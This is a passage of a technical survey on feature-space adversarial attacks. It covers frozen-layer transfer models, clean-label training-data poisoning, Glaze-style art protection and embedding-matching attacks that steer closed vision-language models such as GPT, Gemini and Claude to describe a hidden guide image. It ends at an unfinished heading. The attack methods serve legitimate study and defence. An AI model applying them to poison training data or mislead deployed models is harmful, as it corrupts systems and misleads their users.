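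The attacker can reduce the distance in the published network but cannot control Δ. If fine-tuning shifted the features of every image by the same amount, the match would remain. It breaks when fine-tuning shifts the features of x' and x_g differently. This is likely after enough training, because the two images have very different pixels and match only under the published weights. Freezing fewer layers also helps the victim, since the attacker then has to match an earlier layer, and Sabour and colleagues found early layers much harder to match.

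### LOTS on face recognition and OpenMax

Face recognition systems that compare features often store the average features of several photographs of each person as a template. The people they must recognise are usually not among the network's own classes, so attacks that aim at one of those classes don't apply. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, therefore proposed layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), which reduces the Euclidean loss

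½‖t − φ_k(x)‖²

This is half the squared distance that Sabour and colleagues minimised, but the target t can be any set of features, including a template averaged over many photographs. LOTS also uses gradient steps instead of L-BFGS, which Rozsa and colleagues considered to require too much computation. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and divides it by its largest entry, so that no pixel value moves by more than one level on the 0–255 scale. It subtracts the result from the image and clips any values outside the scale. It rounds a copy of the image to whole pixel values and checks whether the victim accepts the copy. The search continues from the unrounded version, since rounding at every step would erase all changes smaller than half a level. It ends at the first success or after 500 steps.

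LOTS sets no fixed limit on how much the image changes, so Rozsa and colleagues measured afterwards how visible the change was. Their score, PASS, is computed by aligning the original and altered images and comparing their local structure. A score of 1 means the images are identical.

Rozsa and colleagues tested the method on VGG Face, a public network trained on 2,622 people. They took single photographs of twelve people, six of whom were in the training data, and tried to pass each photograph off as every other person in the training data. Two of the systems they attacked compared features with templates, one by Euclidean distance and the other by cosine distance, with thresholds that accepted one in 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people. Every attempt succeeded on these two systems, and about 98% succeeded on the complete network with its classification layer. Attacks on the distance-based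 systems also generally needed changes that were less visible. The failures on the complete network involved roughly the same 41 to 45 targets for every photograph, and Rozsa and colleagues suspected that the network recognises those people poorly.

Rozsa and colleagues concluded that systems using extracted features are easier to attack than the complete classifier. That conclusion depends partly on the threshold, because a distance-based system accepts anything close enough to the template, while the classifier requires the intended person to score higher than 2,621 others. They expected LOTS to succeed with a stricter threshold too, but left open whether the changes would still be hard to see. They said the same of systems that pass the features through a further projection trained with a triplet loss. They couldn't test those systems because the projection for VGG Face was not public.

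*Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017), a follow-up by the same researchers, tested OpenMax as a defence. OpenMax replaces the softmax function. It compares an image's logits with the average logits of each class, and can classify the image as "unknown" if none fits. Its designers had reported that it resisted adversarial images better than softmax. Rozsa and colleagues attacked it on GoogLeNet with eight photographs, using all 999 wrong classes as targets for each. When the attack aimed for artificial logits, with 100 for the target class and −100 for every other, it succeeded 99–100% of the time against softmax but 65–91% against OpenMax, depending on the photograph. When it aimed for the target class's real average logits, the success rate against OpenMax rose to 97–100%, about the same as against softmax.

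The likely reason is that no real image has logits like the artificial vector, so steps towards it can lead to a region that OpenMax treats as unknown. Checking whether an image resembles a real class gives little protection against an attack that copies that class's average. The wrong labels often came with low confidence, though. OpenMax correctly classified one photograph as a stingray with 92.2% confidence, and the changed version as a goldfish with 28.9%. The search stopped as soon as the label changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a confidence threshold would have caught such images.

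### Attacks on models with hidden later layers

In both LOTS studies, the attacker had access to the whole victim model. Wang and colleagues tested the case the frozen-layer argument describes, where the later layers are secret. They call the published network the teacher and the model built on it the student. Their attacker has the teacher's weights but can't see the student's weights or training data. In the basic version, the attacker also knows which teacher the developer used and how many layers they froze, and sends the student only the finished adversarial image.

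The attack again minimises the L2 distance between the features of the changed image and those of the guide at layer K. Wang and colleagues limited the structural dissimilarity (DSSIM) between the changed image and the source, rather than each pixel value. DSSIM is (1 − SSIM)/2, where SSIM is the product of three comparisons, for brightness, contrast and the pattern of pixel values. DSSIM is 0 for identical images and 1 for images with opposite patterns. When Wang and colleagues instead used an L2 limit, set to give a similar success rate, the attack often left visible patterns like tattoos on the faces. They chose the DSSIM limits by eye, so the claim that the changes are unnoticeable rests on their own judgement.

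The attack was tested on four tasks. For each task, the student had whichever number of frozen layers gave the best accuracy, and the attack used 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of source and guide images. The untargeted attack compared five guide images for each source and used the one whose features it could match most closely.

| Task | Teacher | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
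|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The order fits the argument, but the tasks also differ in their teachers, images and DSSIM limits. The limit was 0.003 for faces and flowers and 0.005 for irises, while the paper gives both 0.01 and 0.005 for the same traffic sign result. A cleaner test varied only the layer the attacker tried to match. For traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and was lower at later layers, where the student's weights had moved away from the teacher's. For faces, targeted success was above 88% at layers 13 to 15 but 1.2% at layer 10 and below.

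Untargeted attacks on the iris model worked almost every time, whichever layer the attacker matched. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's sensitivity to noise of any kind, so its 100% success rate in the table is weak evidence that feature matching works.

On each of the four tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the label adversaries made on the teacher caused a student to misclassify. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the student's new classification layer, which has different decision boundaries from the one the attack used. The label attack also seeks the smallest change that fools the teacher, which may have contributed.

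Wang and colleagues then followed public tutorials for three machine learning platforms and attacked the resulting models on their own machines. With only the last layer retrained, targeted attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time on the model from Google's tutorial, 99.4% on Microsoft's and 88.0% on PyTorch's. They could also identify each student's teacher by sending the student a few images designed to produce features of zero in one candidate teacher. If the student uses that teacher, its output for such an image depends only on the last layer's biases, which are nearly equal across classes, so an unusually even output indicates a match. This identification method worked only when the developer had frozen every layer except the last.

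The PyTorch tutorial also offered full fine-tuning, but the attack still succeeded against that version 87.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the fully fine-tuned flower model. Wang and colleagues attribute the high success rate to the short training, 25 passes through the data at a low learning rate, which barely changed the weights. The flower model had 150 passes at a rate ten times higher. The number of classes also matters, because the PyTorch model distinguished only ants from bees, so any misclassification counted as a targeted success, while the flower model had 102 classes. Still, the result shows that unfreezing the layers is not enough to protect a model if training barely changes their weights.

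Later attacks need even less information. *Headless Horseman* (2020) presents an attack that needs no information about the victim's classes and reports that it lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by over 40%. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* likewise assumes that the attacker knows only the public pre-trained network.

### Defences for student models

Fine-tuning more layers is an obvious defence, but it needs more data than many developers have. Wang and colleagues found that, with 50 training photographs per person instead of 90, unfreezing two more layers of the face model cut its accuracy to 19.1%, compared with 97.69% when only the last layer was retrained.

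Wang and colleagues therefore tried a defence that leaves the model unchanged. It deletes a share of the pixels at random from each incoming image, classifies three such versions, and takes a majority vote. On faces, with about 40% of the pixels deleted, targeted success fell from 92.6% to 30.3%, but accuracy also fell from 98.55% to 91.4%, and untargeted attacks still succeeded 92.47% of the time. On the noise-sensitive iris model, deleting just 2% of pixels reduced accuracy to 51.93%, while targeted attacks still succeeded 55.5% of the time. They warned that an attacker who allows for the deletions could get around the defence.

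Retraining the whole student with an extra constraint worked better. The constraint requires the student's features at layer K to differ from the teacher's by at least a set amount, summed over the training images. For faces, this reduced targeted success to 30.87%, with accuracy still at 95.69%. The iris model's accuracy rose from 88.27% to 91.0%, and targeted success against it fell to 12.6%. Retraining also hid the teacher's identity, but it took about two hours for the face model instead of several minutes. Untargeted attacks still succeeded more than 91% of the time against both models. The constraint also has a theoretical gap. It measures the size of the feature difference, Δ, but the attack fails only if Δ differs between the changed image and the guide. An identical shift for every image would satisfy the constraint without giving any protection. The drop in targeted success suggests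 that training did not settle on such a shift in these cases.

They also suggested combining several students built on different teachers, but did not test this. They noted that other researchers had already fooled similar combinations by attacking all the members at once, though with full access to the models.

### Feature collisions in training data

An attacker can also put a feature adversary into the victim's training data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a model to misclassify one particular photograph that the attacker can't alter. They used that photograph as the guide and an image from the class they wanted as the source, and minimised

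‖φ(x') − φ(x_g)‖² + β‖x' − x_s‖²

Here φ gives the features just before the classification layer, and a larger β keeps the changed image closer to the source. If the source image shows a dog and the guide image shows a fish, the changed image still looks like a dog, so a person checking the training data will correctly label it as one, but its features are close to those of the fish. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision.

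When φ is frozen, the attack relies on the same equality as before. If the poisoned image x' and the unaltered fish x_g have exactly the same features, then h(φ(x')) = h(φ(x_g)) for any later layers h. Training on the poisoned image pushes h to output "dog" for those features, and therefore for the fish as well.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3 with only the last layer retrained to separate dogs from fish. One poisoned image among 1,801 training images caused the target to be misclassified in all 1,099 trials, each of which used a different target photograph. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, and accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2% on average. Koh and Liang had earlier reported 57% success on the same task with a different method. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their perfect success rate was partly due to the set-up. The last layer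 had 2,048 trainable weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. With more training images than weights, it might not have been able to fit the poisoned image.

A single poisoned image failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer, this time in a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10. In the frozen network, the decision boundary had rotated by an average of 23 degrees to include the poisoned image, but with full retraining it hardly moved. The early layers changed so that the poisoned frog's features returned to those of other frogs, while the target airplane's stayed among those of other airplanes. In the notation used above, Δ was very different for the two images, because training on the frog's correct label directly penalised the match between their features.

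To overcome this, they used about 50 poisoned images made from different sources and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. The network then had difficulty separating the target from all of them at once, and training pulled the target's features into the wrong class. The attack succeeded in about 60% of 30 trials with birds as targets and dogs as sources. With airplanes and frogs, it succeeded for 53% of random targets and 70% of the airplanes that the network had classified least confidently. The blended images contain some of the target's pixels as well as its features, and Shafahi and colleagues admit that some didn't look clean. They started from trained weights and retrained for only ten passes at a very low learning rate, so the results don't show what would happen to a network trained from scratch.

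Feature collisions also depend on knowing the victim's features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes them as reliable when the attacker has the victim's model, and considers matching features in several networks at once when the attacker doesn't. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) checks whether a training image's label agrees with those of its neighbours in feature space, since a poisoned image labelled "frog" may lie among airplanes there.

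Artists have used the same idea to protect their work from image generators. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe a tool that makes a copy of an artwork in a different style, then slightly changes the original so that its features in a public extractor, such as the one in Stable Diffusion, match those of the copy. Because the two pictures have the same content, the change acts mainly on style, and a model trained on the protected works learns the wrong style. In tests with Stable Diffusion, artists rated the protection successful over 93% of the time, compared with under 5% for unprotected work. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a related tool that poisons a generator's response to particular prompts. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) explains that the tool corrupts the link between a concept's text and its visual representation. Later researchers have tested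 how well such protection survives purification, in which an imitator first tries to clean the images. The preprint *BridgePure* (2024) tested purification on one artist's paintings protected with Glaze 2.1. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, tested six similar methods, though not Glaze or Nightshade, on 300 artworks. Applying one method at one strength to every artwork left 17.8% below the researchers' protection threshold by one measure of style, and 48.4% of the hardest quarter. After strong purification, which removed most of the protection, no combination of method and strength kept many artworks above the threshold.

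## Feature attacks carried over to unseen models

When a victim model keeps a public network's layers frozen, matching two images' features on the attacker's copy also matches them inside the victim. This is not guaranteed when the two networks have different weights, and other networks usually did not assign the guide image's label to the feature adversaries of 2016. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues looked for a version of the attack that would make other networks assign that label.

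### The Activation Attack

Their method, the Activation Attack, minimises the distance

‖φ_k(x') − φ_k(x_g)‖₂

Sabour and colleagues had minimised the square of this distance, but that makes no difference here, because the two gradients differ only in size and the search rescales every gradient to the same size. Instead of L-BFGS-B, the search uses ten steps of a momentum method that other researchers had used to win a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Each step adds the rescaled gradient to the sum of the earlier ones, then moves every pixel value by ε/10 according to the sign of that sum. In the main results ε was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 18 levels out of 255, compared with 10 levels in most of the 2016 experiments.

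Inkawhich and colleagues made adversarial images on one network and tested them on another, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. For each source image, their program picked a wrong class at random. From a small library of images of that class, it then chose as the guide the one whose features were furthest from the source's. On CIFAR-10, they made the adversarial images on DenseNet-121 or VGG19 and tested them mainly on ResNet-50. All three networks had error rates below 7%. On ImageNet, they made the images on DenseNet-121 (about 25% error) and tested them on ResNet-50 (about 24%).

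The method was compared with three attacks that lower the loss for a target label at the model's output. The strongest of these used the same momentum steps as the method, so the table mostly compares objectives rather than search methods. The table reports the method's result for the inner layer that worked best in each case.

| Images made on | Objective | Misclassified by ResNet-50 | Given the target label |
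|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Target label | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Features, layer 21 | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Target label | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | Features, layer 6 | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Target label | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Features, layer 7 | 80.6% | 2.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the feature attack was clearly better than the label attack at producing the chosen label. On ImageNet, it fooled ResNet-50 far more often than the label attack did, but ResNet-50 hardly ever predicted the chosen label.

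Much of the ImageNet failure happened before any transfer. In a supplement, Inkawhich and colleagues report that the feature attack produced the target label on DenseNet-121 only 20.1% of the time, while the label attack almost always did. They suggest that with 1,000 classes, moving close to one example of a class is not enough to land in that class's region. Ten steps may also have been too few, since the slower solver of 2016 usually obtained the guide's label with a smaller pixel limit, although it matched a layer much nearer the output. When the feature attack succeeded on DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 also predicted the target label 8.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the label attack, but the images on which the feature attack succeeded may have been easier ones.

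Two follow-ups from the same group tried to fix this. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) changed the features of several layers at once and reported the best targeted transfer between ImageNet networks at the time. The other method learns how the features of a whole class are distributed, instead of using a single guide image, and changes the image to raise the probability that its features come from that distribution (described in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks*, 2023).

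### Why the layer matters

Inkawhich and colleagues repeated the attack at layers spread through each network. The best layer for VGG19 was in the middle, the seventh of fifteen tested. For DenseNet-121, early and middle layers worked best on ImageNet, but the last layer before the logits worked best on CIFAR-10. The logits were never the best choice. The pattern across layers stayed much the same when the researchers changed the network under attack, which suggests that the pattern depends mainly on the network used to make the images.

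Middle layers may do well because they hold enough class information while still resembling what other networks learn. Early layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so a match there is weak evidence about the label. Late layers carry the class information but may encode it in a way specific to one network. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) describes this as a shift from task-specific to model-specific features. The CIFAR-10 result for DenseNet-121 shows that the shift need not happen before the last inner layer.

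Inkawhich and colleagues also looked for measurable signs that attacks using a layer would transfer well. The layers that worked well tended to separate the classes clearly, with a small angle between the features of two images of the same class and a large angle between those of different classes. Attacks using these layers also produced images that stayed closer to the source in pixel distance but moved further along the two directions in which ordinary images vary most. Neither sign was conclusive, and the layer with the clearest separation was not always the best. No layer of the ImageNet network separated its classes well, which is consistent with the poor targeted results on that network.

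Choosing the best layer after seeing the results overstates how well the method works. The supplement contains a fairer test on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, in which Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layer using only measurements on the attacker's network, then tested the images on five other networks. With images made on DenseNet-121, the feature attack produced the target label 79% to 83% of the time, compared with 68% to 73% for the momentum label attack. With images made on VGG19, it beat the momentum attack by 13 points on average, and beat another label attack that did better on this task by about 7.

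### How a match can survive a change of weights

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a simple model to separate changes to an image from changes made directly to a network's features. One network computes w · φ(x). A second has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The outputs are the same, because

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

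Any change to the pixels therefore affects both outputs equally, but adding a vector δ directly to the features shifts the first output by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best choice for the first network, the second shift is on average about √(2/(πH)) as large as the first, where H is the number of features. For 512 features that is 3.5%, and the second shift is equally likely to be in the intended direction or the opposite one.

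Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. Pixel changes optimised on some of the classifiers worked almost as well on the others, but changes added directly to inner activations rarely did, except to some extent at the first layer.

Feature adversaries fall on the pixel side of this divide. Their objective concerns features, but the attacker changes only the image. In the idealised pair of networks, an exact match even carries over whatever Q is, because φ(x') = φ(x_g) implies Q⁻¹φ(x') = Q⁻¹φ(x_g). Two real networks are not related so neatly. Suppose the second network's features are Q⁻¹φ(x) + r(x), where r(x) is whatever the matrix can't account for. In that network, the changed image and the guide differ by

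Q⁻¹(φ(x') − φ(x_g)) + r(x') − r(x_g)

The attack shrinks the first part but can't control the r terms, much as someone attacking a fine-tuned student can't control Δ. Even if r is small for ordinary photographs, it may be large for an image whose noise the solver has fitted to one network's weights. A closer match on the attacker's network can then make transfer worse.

### A triplet term for targeted attacks

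Another way to improve targeted transfer is to push the image away from its original class as well as towards the target. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2020) does this with a triplet loss on the logits, so its images are label adversaries.

They blamed poor transfer on two faults in earlier attacks. One is that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss fades as the attack succeeds. With respect to each logit, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the desired one, so for the target class it shrinks from −0.5 at a probability of 50% to −0.01 at 99%. Momentum from earlier steps then dominates, and the search keeps moving in nearly the same direction. To avoid this, they replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, which is defined for points inside a ball of radius one:

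d(u, v) = arccosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the logit vector divided by the sum of its entries' absolute values. The vector v is the one-hot target label, with 1 for the target class and 0 for the rest, moved slightly inside the ball. Distances grow without limit near the ball's edge, so the gradient gets larger as the output approaches the target.

The other fault is that an image can move towards the target class and still be close to its original one, so a different network may simply give the correct label. The triplet term addresses this:

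L_trip = max(0, D(l(x'), y_g) − D(l(x'), y_s) + M)

D(l, y) = 1 − |l · y| / (‖l‖₂ ‖y‖₂)

The anchor is l(x'), the logits of the changed image, averaged over several networks. The positive is the one-hot vector y_g for the target class, and the negative is y_s for the original class. This version needs no extra images, unlike FaceNet, which needed three photographs for each triplet. Li, Deng and colleagues added the term to the Poincaré loss with a weight of 0.01 and set M to 0.007.

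Because a one-hot vector picks out a single logit, the triplet term simplifies to

max(0, (|l_s| − |l_g|) / ‖l‖₂ + M)

If three classes have logits of 6 for the original, 3 for the target and 2 for the other, the logit vector has length 7, so the loss is 3/7 + 0.007, or about 0.44. If the attack swaps the first two logits, the loss is zero. At this length, it reaches zero as soon as the target leads by about 0.05. Because this margin is so small, the term mostly acts while the original class is still ahead. The use of absolute values is also odd, since a strongly negative target logit would count as close to the target, but the Poincaré loss works against that outcome.

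The experiment used 1,000 images and six ImageNet classifiers. Li, Deng and colleagues made adversarial versions of the images using five classifiers at once and tested them on the sixth, holding out each classifier in turn. They allowed 20 steps and changes of up to 16 levels per pixel value. They also combined the losses with random image transformations and gradient smoothing, two existing methods for improving transfer. The table gives the average targeted success rate.

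| Aid to transfer | Loss | On the five networks | On the held-out network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | Cross-entropy | 81.2% | 29.1% |
| Random transformations | Poincaré | 85.2% | 35.9% |
| Random transformations | Poincaré and triplet | 88.2% | 38.0% |
| Gradient smoothing | Cross-entropy | 80.4% | 30.6% |
| Gradient smoothing | Poincaré | 84.9% | 38.3% |
| Gradient smoothing | Poincaré and triplet | 86.3% | 39.4% |

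The triplet term alone raised success on held-out networks by 2.1 points with random transformations and 1.1 with smoothing. The Poincaré distance accounts for most of the improvement over cross-entropy. The triplet term helped on every held-out network in both settings, so the gain is probably real, although some individual differences were as small as 0.2 points. It is less clear that the term improves transfer itself, because it also raised success on the five networks used to make the images. With random transformations, the held-out success rate rose only from about 42% to 43% of the rate on those five. Li, Deng and colleagues found that fewer images kept their original label on the held-out network, as they had intended.

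Networks trained on adversarial images resisted the attacks much better. With random transformations, targeted success on the three such networks tested was at most 1.5% for every loss. With smoothing and the triplet term, it was between 8.4% and 18.1%.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) later argued, in *On Success and Simplicity*, that researchers had stopped their targeted attacks after too few steps. With more steps, simply raising the target logit worked at least as well as more complex losses. The 20-step comparison therefore doesn't show whether the triplet term would still help in a longer search. Li (2025), in *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient*, still uses the idea of moving away from other classes, but combines it with a competing untargeted attack that disturbs the search at each round. Li reports gains in targeted transfer over similar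 earlier methods of 16.1% on convolutional networks and 21.4% on vision transformers.

### Matching embeddings against vision-language models

Most recent work on transfer concerns vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text. An image encoder turns the picture into features, often called an embedding, and a language model uses them to write the answer. The companies that sell such models don't publish their encoders, but anyone can download CLIP, a family of encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Researchers can use public encoders to make feature adversaries, then check whether a closed model describes the guide image instead of the source.

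*MAA* (2025) found that attacks on models linking images and text were much weaker on unseen models, but worked better when the unseen model shared training objectives, training schemes or architecture with the original model.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) introduced M-Attack, which maximises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a random crop of the changed image and a crop of the guide, averaged over three CLIP encoders. The crops vary from step to step, so the match can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

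The researchers used two tests of success. In the first, the closed model described both the changed image and the guide, and the attack succeeded if a language model scored the similarity of the descriptions above 0.3. In the second, GPT-4o checked the changed image's description for keywords that the researchers had written for the guide, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". The table gives results for 100 images with changes of up to 16 levels per pixel value.

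| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 16% | 3% |

The high rates in the first column come from a lenient test. Most of the changed images made GPT-4o mention something from the guide, but few made it describe the guide fully. Smaller pixel changes worked less well. Success measured by the similarity score fell to 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini and 5% on Claude 3.5 at 8 levels, and to 26%, 11% and 1% at 4 levels. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. The researchers suggest this is because the reasoning models reason only in text, after the same kind of encoder has already encoded the picture incorrectly.

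When they matched whole images without cropping, they got the highest similarity on the public encoders but the lowest success on the closed models, as one would expect if the search had fitted the noise to those particular encoders. Using one encoder instead of three also lowered success considerably.

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, kept the idea of matching embeddings but added local detail. An encoder of this type gives one embedding for the whole image and others for its patches. Their method, FOA-Attack, minimises

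1 − cos(X, Y) + η Σ C_ab π_ab

where X and Y are the embeddings of the whole changed image and the whole guide. For the second part, the program groups each image's patch embeddings into a few clusters. C_ab is one minus the similarity between cluster a of the changed image and cluster b of the guide, and π_ab is how much of a it assigns to b. An optimal-transport algorithm chooses the assignments to make the total cost low, so a region of the changed image can match a region elsewhere in the guide. The method also gives more weight to encoders on which the loss is falling slowly, so that easy ones don't dominate. Jia and colleagues report better transfer than earlier methods, especially to closed models.

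*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced a weakness of M-Attack to its crops. Gradients from successive steps pointed in almost unrelated directions, even when the crops overlapped heavily. A vision transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so a slight shift changes the contents of every patch. Cropping the guide as well changes the target at each step. The revised attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over many crops, which keeps what the crops have in common and reduces the rest. It also crops the guide less severely and adds images with similar embeddings as further guides. The success rate rose from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The revision also changed the set of public encoders, so the gains don't come from the loss alone.

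Success rates are much lower under a stricter test. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) compared M-Attack with a newer method, PRAF-Attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the similarity score exceeded 0.8.

| Model | M-Attack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
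| Gemini 3.1 | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 9.3% | 25.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 13.2% | 30.7% |

At a threshold of 0.9, M-Attack succeeded on 6.4% of images with GPT-4o and at most 2% with the other models. PRAF-Attack used five public encoders and M-Attack used three, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

A model's resistance to these attacks doesn't depend consistently on which company made it. Claude models were the hardest to fool in the 2025 tests, but in 2026 M-Attack succeeded about twice as often on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on GPT-6 Astra. Without access to the encoders, outside researchers can't tell whether a resistant model has a better defence or just an encoder less like CLIP.

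Fooling a model also remains easier than choosing its answer. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) tested M-Attack on open models under its own conditions. M-Attack fooled UniDiffuser 73.3% of the time but produced the intended content only 23.1% of the time. On several other open models, the rates were about 30% to 40% for fooling and 4% to 11% for the intended content.

Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) apply a feature attack to video in *FeatureFool*. They use feature maps from one network to alter a video and report over 70% success against video classifiers without querying them. A different method, also called FeatureFool (2020), changes still images.

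## Triplet losses in image matching, for attack and for defence

Like many face recognition systems, some other image systems compare an image's features with those of other images instead of outputting a label or description. An attacker who can move an image's features therefore has no classification layer to get past. Product image search and person re-identification both sort their results by distance. The first lists the products closest to a customer's photograph, and the second searches for a pedestrian seen by one camera in pictures from other cameras.

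An image's rank depends on how close it is to the query compared with the other images in the list, so moving it closer changes its rank only if it passes another image. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) expresses this relative ordering as a triplet loss and uses it to move chosen images up or down the list.

### Moving an image up or down a list

Zhou and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. A dishonest seller could alter a product photograph to raise the ranking of their own product or lower a competitor's. Someone who intercepts a customer's query image could alter it to raise or lower the ranking of chosen products.

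A rank is a whole number, so it gives the attacker no useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a sum of comparisons. To raise a candidate image for a set of queries Q in a collection X, the attacker searches for a changed version c' that minimises

Σ_q Σ_x max(0, D(q, c') − D(q, x))

The sums run over every query q in Q and every image x in X. Each term is a triplet loss with a margin of zero, in which the query is the anchor, the changed image is the positive and x is the negative. Suppose there is only one query, three other images lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from it, and the candidate lies at 0.7. Two images are closer than the candidate, so the loss is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the attacker moves the candidate to 0.4, only one image is closer and the loss falls to 0.2. To lower a candidate's rank instead, the attacker swaps the two distances in the formula.

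With a single query, the triplet form makes little difference. Only c' changes, so the gradient always points in the same direction as the gradient of D(q, c'), and the search uses only the gradient's signs. The result is a feature adversary with the query as its guide, except that the search can stop once the candidate is at the top. With several queries, the form matters because each query is weighted in proportion to the number of images still ahead of the candidate in that query's list.

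If the attacker changes the query instead, its distances to all the products change at once. Minimising the loss pulls the query towards the chosen product and away from the products ranked above it. The customer might notice side effects, such as shelves and toasters in a search for lamps, so Zhou and colleagues added a second term that keeps the five most relevant other products near the top.

Their largest test was on Stanford Online Products, a set of 120,000 eBay photographs, and used a network trained with the ordinary triplet loss. They gave each rank as a percentage of the full list, with 0% at the top. The table shows the average rank for one query and one product when no pixel value could change by more than 1% of its range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255.

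| Image changed | Aim | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Raise | 50% | 0.0% |
| Product | Lower | 1.9% | 99.7% |
| Query | Raise | 50% | 4.8% |
| Query | Lower | 0.5% | 54.9% |

A product photograph changed to rank higher for ten queries at once still rose to 2.6% on average. A query changed to raise ten products brought them only to 25.8%, probably because one image can't be close to ten unrelated products. The second term also considerably weakens query attacks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the query attack lowered a chosen image to 94.1% without that term but only to 8.6% with it, at a much larger pixel limit.

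These attacks used the victim network's own gradients and were much weaker on other networks. Digits altered using a small convolutional network rose in the rankings from 50% to 2.1% on that network, where 0% is the top, but only to 31.3% on ResNet-18.

### Making re-identification fail

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*, wanted to make searches fail in general, without promoting any particular image. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce noise for any photograph of a pedestrian. Its main loss is a triplet loss with the roles reversed:

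max(0, max_d ‖f(x') − f(d)‖² − min_s ‖f(x') − f(s)‖² + M)

Here d stands for any photograph in the batch of another person, and s for any photograph in the batch of the same person. Training the generator pulls the changed photograph towards the most distant d and pushes it away from the nearest s. The loss reaches zero only when every d is closer to the changed photograph than every s by at least M.

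Wang and colleagues measured rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries for which the first result shows the right person. On the Market-1501 dataset, the accuracy of AlignedReID, one of the best systems at the time, fell from 91.8% to 1.4% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, and to 24.4% when the limit was 10. The other nine systems they attacked on that dataset fell to 5.0% or less.

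The full method also included a label loss, since the victim networks had learned to classify the people in their training data. AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy fell to 4.5% with the reversed triplet loss alone, to 13.7% with Wang and colleagues' own label loss alone, and to 28.5% with a conventional label loss. These results support attacking the ranking directly, but the 28.5% figure understates the strength of label attacks. Wang and colleagues say that the conventional loss conflicted with the term in their method that keeps the noise inconspicuous, and two existing attacks reduced the same system's accuracy to about 10%.

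The noise also worked on systems the generator had not trained against. Noise learned on AlignedReID reduced rank-1 accuracy from 90.6% to 14.8% on one such system and from 88.6% to 31.7% on another.

### Three ways to build a defensive triplet

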